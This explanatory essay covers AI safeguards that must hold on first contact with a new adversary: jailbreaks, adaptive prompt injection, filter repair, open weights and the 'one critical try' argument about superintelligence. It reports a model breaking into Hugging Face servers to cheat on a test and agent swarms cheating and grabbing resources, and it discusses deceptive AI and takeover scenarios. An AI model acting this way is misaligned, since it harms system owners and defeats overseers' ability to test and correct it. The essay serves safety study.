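# AI Safeguards That Must Work the First Time They Meet a New Adversary

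## What it means to have no second try

AI safeguards are measures developers take to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, and trying to give it aims that people would endorse, which is called alignment. Most safeguards improve when somebody breaks them and the developers repair the weakness. But some have to work the first time a new adversary encounters them, because a repair would be too late or impossible.

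The same filter can belong to either group. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own servers behind a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and somebody finds a wording that gets past it. The company spots the breach in its logs, retrains the filter, and has the repaired version running for every user by the next day. For example, in 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way past the protections of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the computer systems the agent could access. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

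Now suppose the company had published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does) along with the same filter. Anyone can run such an open-weight model on their own machine, where, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, the developer cannot control inputs or outputs. The company can still write a better filter the next day, and people who want the protection will install it, but the person who found the wording will keep the old copy or delete the filter.

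### Attackers, attacks and how to count them

An adversary is anything that searches for a way to make a safeguard fail. It can be a person, a program, or the AI system that the safeguard is meant to restrain. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests. Developers use red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses before adversaries do. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines "red teaming" more broadly as any structured search for flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour that nobody foresaw.

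A static attack stays the same whatever the defence does, while an adaptive attack changes according to how the particular defence works or responds. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that one guard cut a static attack's success nearly to zero on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When the attacker could revise after each failure, the system was still compromised in roughly one episode in three. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Defences with low failure rates against static attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

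The 50% figure for adaptive attacks comes from only 40 cases, drawn from a "vulnerable subset", so it doesn't give the rate across all cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but running every adaptive attack on all of them would have cost too much. The direction of the gap is believable, since the other experiment found it too, but its size is uncertain.

The attack success rate is usually the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, although *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the definition varies between studies. Some studies count attempts, while others count harmful requests and allow many attempts at each. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing rates that measure different things.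 The number of attempts alone can change the rate. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate against the same safeguards would be only about 7% per attempt.

None of these rates directly measures first-encounter robustness, which is how well a safeguard holds against a kind of attack or attacker its builders had not seen when they finalized its design.

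### How new is a new attack?

An attack is least novel when it uses a known trick with a different request. A developer who has seen the trick should be able to stop it, but some safeguards fail even against attacks that are not new at all. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when the safety organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in May 2026, a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

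*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence can block a jailbreak strategy after seeing one successful example of it. The researchers used six strategies against three language models, each behind an input filter. Another language model wrote about a thousand imitations of each example, and the researchers retrained the filter on them. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6% on average. For variants of the strategies that the filter had not seen, it fell by 93.6%. This left 6.4% of the original success rate for the variants, sixteen times the 0.4% left for the original strategies. Every variant was derived from a strategy the defence had already met, so the experiment did not test the defence against a wholly unfamiliar one.

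A new type of attack takes a route that the builders did not consider. The break-in to ChatGPT Agent came close to being one. CAISI's team found two software weaknesses and at first thought them useless, because the product's design seemed to block them. The weaknesses became dangerous only when the team combined them with an attack on the AI itself. Each part of the attack belonged to a known field of security work, but someone checking only one field could have passed the product as safe.

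A new kind of attacker may use old methods. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model under evaluation had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help it cheat on the test. The model used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws, as intruders have long done, but it was surprising that the intruder was an AI model. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own servers. Damage from a thoroughly new attacker can therefore still be containable, so whether a safeguard gets a second try depends on something other than the attacker's novelty.

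### Why repair fails

A failure is irrecoverable when nobody can undo the harm or repair the safeguard in time to matter. The simplest case is permanent harm. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, a better filter next week does not take them back. Peng and colleagues, who favour fast repair, concede that it may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm. They expect it to do better where misuse takes many exchanges, or where people tend to test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. In both cases, the developer has a chance to see the method early.

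In other cases, a fix exists but cannot reach every copy of the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Websites that distribute models can take them down, which deters casual misusers, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. The problem also affects capable, recent models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

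Finally, there may be nobody left able to apply the fix. A spaceflight accident shows a mild form of this problem. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when, on 11 November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers could not send a correction, and NASA never regained contact. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky retells the case in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He argues that a channel for corrections makes a distant machine easier to repair, but that the machine is out of reach again if anything breaks the channel. In the severe form, an AI system gains enough power to stop people from correcting it. Building such a system would be a critical try, an attempt whose failure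 prevents further attempts.

### What repair is worth

While every breach is small, a simple formula gives the expected loss from a weakness:

expected loss = breaches per day × days to detect and fix × loss per breach

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day, 1% succeed, and the developer takes three days to notice the problem and fix it. That makes 10 breaches a day and 30 in all. If each costs $1,000 to repair, the weakness costs $30,000. Fixing it in one day would cut the cost to $10,000, and so would a filter that let through a third as many attacks. A fast repair team can therefore make a mediocre safeguard as good as a strong one with a slow team.

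Fixing safeguards after each attack is a reasonable way to run a hosted product, and OpenAI has done this with the UK AI Security Institute. From May to August 2025, the institute's testers attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker before they finished. But an attacker who has downloaded a model can practise on it unobserved.

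The formula works only if the loss per breach is limited. Suppose instead that one breach in a thousand is terminal, meaning that it does irreversible harm. The thirty breaches during a three-day repair then carry a 3% chance of a terminal one (1 − 0.999³⁰), and a one-day repair lowers the chance to 1%. After a hundred weaknesses, the chance that a terminal breach has occurred is 95% with three-day repairs and 63% with one-day repairs. As long as new weaknesses keep appearing, faster repair delays a terminal breach but does not prevent it. Yudkowsky compares such projects to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who runs out of money cannot place another bet, however good it would have been.

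If every breach is terminal, the time to repair no longer matters. At 1,000 attempts a day and a 1% success rate, the first breach comes after 100 attempts on average, or less than two and a half hours. For a 99% chance of getting through a year without a breach, the attackers' success rate would have to be about one in 36 million per attempt from the first day, since the developer could not learn from a failure. This arithmetic treats all attempts as independent and equally good, so it overstates the defence's chances if attackers adapt.

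### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a similar boundary in 2021 for AI systems in general. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. A setting is not low-stakes if the AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from the people in charge of it. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do serious damage before anyone can respond.

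Christiano also stated the idea mathematically. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions before the system can learn from what has happened, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a system whose total results fall short of a well-aligned one's by no more than roughly ρ × k × √T. A hundred times as many decisions then raise the limit on total loss only tenfold, and the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The product ρk corresponds to loss per breach and time to fix in the simpler formula. If one decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the total value at stake and the guarantee is worthless. Even at low stakes, the guarantee is not fully proved for modern AI. The standard proof covers only a well-behaved class of learning problems, and Christiano's case for extending it to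 neural networks is heuristic.

In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to foresee a new adversary. The system does badly for a while, but they retrain it on the new attacks and the total damage stays small. In a high-stakes setting, the safeguard has to handle attacks for which no data exist yet, so the relevant measure is how well it handles an attack the first time it meets one.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety, though. Christiano himself describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes, none of them decisive, because people cannot understand what their AI systems are doing. In the loss formula, the detection time then has no upper limit. A process can also be unrecoverable as a whole even if it consists of many small, recoverable steps. In Yudkowsky's example, the founders of a shoe company can try many shoe designs but get only one try at building the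 company.

The reasons repairs fail do not apply equally to software flaws, published weights and the alignment of very powerful AI. The most relevant software flaws here are zero-days, which attackers can use before the maker knows about them or has released a fix.

| Case | Is the harm permanent? | Can a fix reach every copy? | Is anyone left able to apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day in software | Sometimes: stolen data stays stolen, but owners can often restore a damaged system | Mostly, though some owners install fixes late or never | Almost always |
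| Published weights | Depends on what the model enables people to do | No | Yes, but only on copies whose holders cooperate |
| Alignment of very powerful AI | Yes, if the system takes control | Perhaps not, if the system has copied itself | Perhaps not: this is the centre of the argument for a single attempt |

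## The argument that aligning very powerful AI allows only one attempt

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an early version of the argument that covered more than AI. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and even world wars by living through them, limiting the damage and adjusting. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to adjust, so people have to foresee the threat and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened. One of his examples was a superintelligent AI that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

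Bostrom acknowledged that some existential risks have milder precedents. For example, small meteors hit the Earth often enough to help scientists estimate the danger from a large one. But he saw no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks. Much of the later dispute about AI is over whether today's systems can provide similar evidence about the dangers of much more powerful ones.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, with this idea at its centre. He wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous. He did not call alignment impossible in principle, and thought that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas held up. His standard for success was also low, since he would have accepted a powerful AI with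 a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he also expected a deadline, because he thought that about two years after one group could build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others could too.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made the case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare alignment to three unforgiving kinds of engineering, which Kraus (2025) summarises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for odd cases the defenders missed, and with a superintelligence the attacker could be the system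 they are trying to secure. In his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky mostly tries to explain what "one shot" means, because he believed that many AI researchers had misunderstood it.

### What the argument assumes

The full argument needs five claims:

1. Some AI, or some group of AIs, will be able to disempower humanity if it tries.
2. From then on, people are safe only if the AI's motives keep it from trying.
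3. If it tries, people do not get another attempt.
4. Any test that people are sure to survive differs from the real situation, because the AI in the test cannot take over.
5. What people learn from such tests will not be enough to get the real situation right.

If the first three claims are true, running such an AI is a critical try. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024, this does not establish how likely failure is. By definition, nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe, even one whose risk was too small to worry about. Someone who drank deadly poison from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake, but almost no bottles contain poison. The same goes for a small, harmless-looking experiment near a supervolcano. To get from "one attempt" to "we will probably fail", Yudkowsky also needs the last two claims and a reason to think that AI's motives go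 wrong by default.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's reasons. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, and expects them to be the wrong ones if developers use anything like current methods. In the book's analogy, as Kraus reports it, evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and they ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, training an AI to behave helpfully could leave it with strange goals that only show up in new surroundings. Kraus objects that nobody oversaw evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, try out clever test cases and change course. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it depends on the engineers' tests revealing the problem, which would contradict the fourth and fifth claims.

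Some deadly threats allow more than one attempt to stop them. If astronomers spot an asteroid early enough for two deflection missions before the deadline, engineers can learn from the failure of the first. A shield built close to the Earth would have to work the first time, since nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence is more like relying on the shield, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued, because a misaligned one could stop people from launching a corrected version.

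### Could AI overpower everyone?

Carlsmith calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans a "decisive strategic advantage". He distinguishes four kinds, each of which would have its own first critical try.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
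| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and could coordinate to do it | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and make it hard for them to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if many AIs sought power within a short period, even separately | Very hard, since cutting communication between the AIs is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

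Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent the unilateral kind and should try to. But the natural way to restrain one superhuman AI is with others. A company that fears a superhuman hacker will want a superhuman defender, and an army facing automated weapons will want its own. Each such step makes it harder for one AI to take over alone but increases what the AIs could do together. Carlsmith suggests relying on tools that are not agents, and on technologies that favour defence, wherever they are good enough.

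Many AIs might try to seize power at the same time without conspiring, for example because a war or natural disaster had weakened human institutions. One visible attempt might also prompt others, either because it was going well or because other AIs expected a crackdown if it failed.

The events of 2026 make coordination between AIs look less hypothetical. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. Those agents were far from able to take over, but anyone whose plan depends on AIs failing to cooperate now has to explain why they would fail.

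Kraus's more general reason for doubting the claim about takeover is that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus notes that each step depends on somebody's weak security. If AI companies and biology laboratories protected themselves better, and cheap language models read everything the AI wrote, a real Sable could fail early. Inventing new weapons might also require slow experiments, however intelligent the AI is. And billions of people, perhaps with billions of capable AI agents, would have an interest in stopping it.

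Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent AIs could bargain with each other instead of keeping each other in check. If none of them cares about people, they can all do better by dividing up what people have than by enforcing human laws on one another. He adds that if the checks fail, everyone is dead, so having many AIs still leaves only one attempt. He is right about that, but checks can still lower the chance that one bad AI is fatal. The bargaining argument also assumes that developers fail to align any of the AIs, which is part of what he is trying to prove.

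Some well-known forecasters think AI of this power may be near. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the economist Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI improving AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. These are personal judgements, and a system better than every expert would not necessarily be able to take over. But even Erdil's figure is too high for anyone to dismiss the first claim.

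### Motives and further attempts

Once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, the second claim follows from the definition, because the AI can take over if it chooses and people therefore depend on its choices. The open question is how long people can put off that situation. As long as they can notice that things are going badly and shut the system down, the try is not critical. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, a writer who runs war games about AI suggested two ways to make a first critical try safer. Developers could rehearse it very realistically, so that it is less of a first try, or add layers of monitoring, so that it is less critical because a mistake is no longer catastrophic. The same commenter put much hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, because it might expose a problem while people can still act.

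Yudkowsky replied by asking what happens after the developers catch the problem. If they carry on because a competitor is close behind, they have only postponed the disaster. In several of the commenter's war games, AIs warned their companies' heads that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the players in charge continued because of the race. War games are weak evidence about what real executives would do, but these do show that a warning helps only if someone is willing to stop.

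The phrase "only one attempt" can also make the task sound easier than the argument implies. An AI strong enough to be dangerous might help to build a stronger one, which might build another, and each generation could be a critical try. The war-game commenter would guess at a two-thirds chance of success for a single critical try, if the only other problem were the usual over-optimism. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. In general, if the chance of failure at try *i* is *pᵢ*, the chance of surviving all of them is

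(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If ten such tries were independent, developers would need to keep the risk of failure at each to about 1% to have a 90% chance of getting through them all. But the tries are unlikely to be independent. A flaw that one generation of AI passes on to the next would cause several linked failures, while a reliable alignment method would protect all later generations.

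Another commenter pointed out that it isn't clear which event counts as the critical try. Many researchers hope to hand over most alignment work to AIs that are trustworthy but not yet superintelligent. The critical try could then be the whole handover, the first moment when those AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the launch of the superintelligence they eventually build. This matters a lot when deciding what to test, because AIs that do alignment research need to be competent and honest researchers as well as harmless.

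Some mistakes with a superintelligence would be recoverable, and Yudkowsky claims only that a sufficiently bad one would be final. Like the founders of the shoe company in his example, France had many chances at small things, such as winning a skirmish, but only one chance to prepare for the German invasion of 1940. The analogy does not show whether alignment mistakes tend to resemble lost skirmishes or a lost war, which is an empirical question.

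### Why a safe test differs from the real thing

The fourth claim, the most distinctive part of the argument, is that developers can survive a failed experiment only if the AI in it is unable to kill everyone. An AI that reasons well would know that it could not win, so its behavior would only show developers how it acts when rebellion is pointless. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The same person might repay ten dollars but steal a billion, because the larger theft could be worth the consequences.

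Better testing cannot remove this difference. A test in which the AI really could take over would be the dangerous situation itself. Developers can try to make an AI believe it could take over, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may see through the deception. Developers also need to know that the AI's mind will work the same way once it is much more capable. That knowledge would have to come from a theory of AI minds that has never been tested at that level of capability.

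A test always differs somewhat from the real thing, however, and most of the time the difference does no harm. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave the example of a machine built in America that still works in Australia. A difference matters if it is of a kind that breaks the safeguard. Yudkowsky believes there are many such differences and that one could be enough.

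Two researchers could agree on how the real situation differs from the tests and still disagree about whether the project is reckless, because they assign different risks to each difference. Suppose there are ten important differences, and each has an independent 5% chance of defeating the alignment. The alignment then holds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each difference has a 20% chance, it holds about 11% of the time. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, and the assumption of independence is crude.

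The change from safe to lethal may also be gradual. Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. One possible reason is a sudden jump in ability. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the best. A similar jump in general ability could make the first dangerous AI very unlike the last safe one. If ability rises slowly, each generation will resemble the one before it, and methods that worked on one may well work on the next.

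Even a smooth rise in AI capability would give people enough time only if they could learn and act faster than the situation got worse. The fall of France is a better analogy here. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed faster. The invasion was continuous, one battalion after another, but France could not study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

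An AI might also reveal bad motives early by attempting a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a stronger AI that had different goals. A failed attempt would give people a warning and something to study. But developers would learn less from it about a more patient AI than about one willing to gamble.

### Learning something and learning enough

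In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano accused him of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thought people would learn a lot by ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AIs might start to deceive people before they were good at it, giving developers some chances to practise.

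Yudkowsky says in *Irretrievability* that he never believed the second claim, or that people should work everything out from pure theory. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and from tests on Earth, and would have done far worse without them, but it still lost spacecraft. He thinks the question is whether such lessons are enough, and that people who answer "but we can learn from smaller AIs" don't address it.

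Christiano's charge seems to be a mild exaggeration, as one commenter who went back to the text called it. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky does say that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so he never claims that nothing can be learned. But he is very gloomy about what that information would be worth, which gave readers some grounds for thinking he saw little point in experiments. For example, he guessed that the problem of an AI deliberately looking more aligned than it is would appear about as early as the average alignment problem. From this he concluded that about half of all the alignment problems of superintelligence would first show up after an AI could deceive its developers, though he said himself that he was guessing from ignorance.

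The remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs applies to stronger ones. Marks, in the same comment thread, accepts that there will be critical tries. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of ability, and that earlier work with weaker AIs can change that chance substantially. How much it changes depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar those AIs are to the next ones. He complains that Yudkowsky lists ways such work can fail without engaging with the most plausible reasons to expect it to help. This is the strongest criticism of *Irretrievability*, because the essay's historical examples show that learning can fall short but can't be used to estimate how far short it will fall for AI.

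If current trends continue, developers will have many visible failures to learn from. One alignment researcher, replying to a version of Yudkowsky's argument, thought it very unlikely that AIs would go from coding assistants to managers to rulers while still seeming perfectly helpful. In this researcher's view, if the world ends badly, people will have had many chances and missed them all. The incidents that Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien review fit this view, since the AI agents misbehaved openly and people survived.

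But a company can see a failure without fixing its cause. Another participant in that discussion described a cycle in which a company notices a problem, does too little to understand it, and patches it so that it occurs less often and the product can be used. What remains is harder to detect, and the company trains a more capable model. Throughout this cycle, the falling rate of bad behaviour would look like progress. Outsiders also can't learn from failures they haven't heard about, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien complain that OpenAI disclosed its summer incidents late and made them sound milder than they were.

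In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if developers can see problems and fix them one by one, humanity probably survives anyway. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore work on the cases where this process fails. It would fail if an AI's abilities jumped suddenly or if an AI deceived its developers. It can also fail unnoticed, for instance when training on human approval teaches a system to hide its faults. Wentworth's argument is about where to direct effort, so it can be sound even if such cases are unlikely. But he assumes that developers will fix the problems they can, and the patching cycle is a reason to doubt that.

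Other critics object that nobody can check the argument. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists, among the replies to the book, "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Nobody could observe the final event and then report on it, but the claim about transfer has consequences that people can check now. It would support Yudkowsky if alignment methods developed on one generation of models regularly failed on the next in ways researchers had not predicted, and it would count against him if the methods kept working through large jumps in ability, though he could still say that the largest jump was yet to come. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about this kind of evidence. A main issue in their debate was how much people can infer from the fairly nice behaviour of today's AIs about future AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people.

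Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism about experiments but is still very worried. He thinks that fixing current faults in training will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will work out the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and that he wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Yudkowsky and Christiano now disagree less about what to do next than one would expect from their argument over the critical try.

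### Spacecraft, rockets and bombs

The engineering cases in this debate are evidence about how tests differ from first use. Viking 1 was lost when an update cut off the means of sending further updates, which shows that the equipment used for repairs can also break. For an AI, the equivalent is people's ability to retrain it or turn it off, and a careless change could damage that ability as badly as an attack.

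Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, is also a good example of getting something right the first time. It landed successfully and ran for six years on a mission planned for about three months. The fatal mistake came during routine maintenance, long after the risky part was over, so calling Viking a failed first attempt ignores most of what it did.

The loss of Mars Observer fits Yudkowsky's argument better. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, an excellent understanding of the physics, and test chambers on Earth. Each part of the system could pass its tests, but no test had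 reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in vacuum and zero gravity.

NASA recovered from the loss of Mars Observer. The people who built the spacecraft had only one attempt, but the space programme was able to try again. In 1996 it launched Mars Global Surveyor, which carried several of the same kinds of instruments and succeeded. This makes the loss a weaker analogy for extinction, but no weaker as evidence that thorough tests miss problems.

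Rockets show how a success can mislead engineers about the next design. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight. Its navigation software came partly from the smaller Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, a number grew too large for the space the program allowed, and the guidance system shut down. Ariane 4's flights had tested the software thoroughly, but only at speeds Ariane 4 could reach. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on three flights before reaching orbit on its fourth, in 2008. But the American Saturn V flew successfully on its first launch in 1967, and the first space shuttle to go into orbit, in 1981, carried two astronauts and brought them home.

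The success rate of first flights across many new rockets would show how often competent teams fail despite tested parts and well-understood physics. Comparing it with the rate for later flights would show how much they learn only by flying. But the first-flight rate would be a poor estimate of the chance of aligning a superintelligence, because it depends on the consequences of failure as well as the difficulty of the task. Rocket builders choose how much risk to accept, and a company that can afford to lose a few rockets may launch early because flying is the quickest way to find faults. If a failed launch would have killed everyone, engineers would have tested for far longer or not launched at all.

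Other differences between rockets and AI point in both directions. Rockets look like the easier case because they do not behave well in tests in order to get launched, and because engineers understand combustion much better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. But rockets also run so close to the limits of their materials that a small fault destroys the vehicle within seconds, whereas an AI with slightly wrong aims might do only slightly wrong things. The base rate of rocket failures does not show which of these differences matters more. Yudkowsky himself says that space probes succeed more often than not, so the history of spaceflight is much better evidence that first attempts are hard than that they fail.

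*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954 whose yield physicists had to predict beforehand. The bomb's designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that one of them, lithium-7, would play no part in the explosion. But it turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, much faster than they had expected. The fallout caused deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers were outstanding scientists, and their calculations would have been fine if they had included the lithium-7 reaction.

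Earlier, in 1946, physicists had studied whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life. They correctly concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that the error was in the lithium calculation instead. The two calculations required different things, so one success and one failure don't imply a 50% success rate. To predict the yield, the designers needed to know about every reaction that added much energy. To rule out ignition, the physicists needed only to show that the burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it, and they could use pessimistic assumptions. A conclusion with a wide margin can survive some errors. For AI, the comparable question is whether anyone can find a safety condition with that kind of margin, which depends partly on what mathematics can guarantee.

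Carlsmith's example of a technical success on the first try is the Moon landing, which Apollo 11 achieved in July 1969. Before that, Apollo 8 had carried a crew around the Moon, and Apollo 10 had flown a lander down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. The programme had also learned from a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground rehearsal in 1967. According to Carlsmith, people usually get hard things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough and leaving as little as possible for the final step.

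Apollo therefore succeeded by learning in stages, which shows that a first attempt isn't bound to fail. It doesn't show that AI developers can do the same. The Moon's gravity was the same for Apollo 10 as for Apollo 11, and a failed landing would have killed two or three astronauts but left NASA with rockets for another attempt. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares the projects by the person-years they need, and estimates that alignment is harder than the steam engine but probably easier than Apollo. It estimates that perhaps 10% to 20% of the work is done, and that the rest is not on track to be finished before superintelligence arrives. Person-years don't measure how much of the work people can do before the dangerous step.

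A forum essay, *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, argues for optimism by comparing AI to bridges. Engineers with good enough plans can be sure a bridge will stand without building it a hundred times. Researchers could likewise look for a sound method before the first attempt to build a dangerous AI, and could spend decades on it if they had the time. The essay also notes that AlphaGo, the Go-playing AI, kept playing Go as it improved and never switched to chess. This second example is weak because AlphaGo could only choose moves in Go, while companies now build AI agents to do almost anything on a computer.

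Yudkowsky could accept the point about bridges. He thinks careful engineers succeed at unforgiving projects mainly because they choose projects that ought to work for well-understood reasons. His example is an aerospace engineer asked to use NASA's methods to build a highly contagious virus that stops ageing. The engineer would refuse, because no amount of checking can make up for not knowing what a working design looks like. Yudkowsky says scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model. If he is right, alignment today is like a lunar programme that has not yet worked out the laws of motion and should not be setting a launch date.

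## What a record of passed tests proves about the next attack

An AI developer can attack its own safeguard thousands of times before release. If the safeguard stops every attack, that record puts an upper limit on how often it fails, though the limit is higher than most people would guess. The limit also holds only if later attacks resemble the tests, and adversaries have good reason to use attacks that differ from them.

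### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails against a share p of attacks, and each test is an independent draw from the same pool of attacks that the safeguard will meet later. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record over n tests would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, which they call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death may still have a true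 death rate of 3%.

A safeguard that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, the probability of at least one failure in another 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A perfect safeguard would produce the same test record, so 1,000 tests are too few to tell the two apart.

The number of tests required grows quickly when a single breach is terminal. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard meets the earlier target of one failure in 36 million attempts, the developer would need almost 110 million tests without a failure.

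### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what could be concluded about a program that had run for some time without failing.

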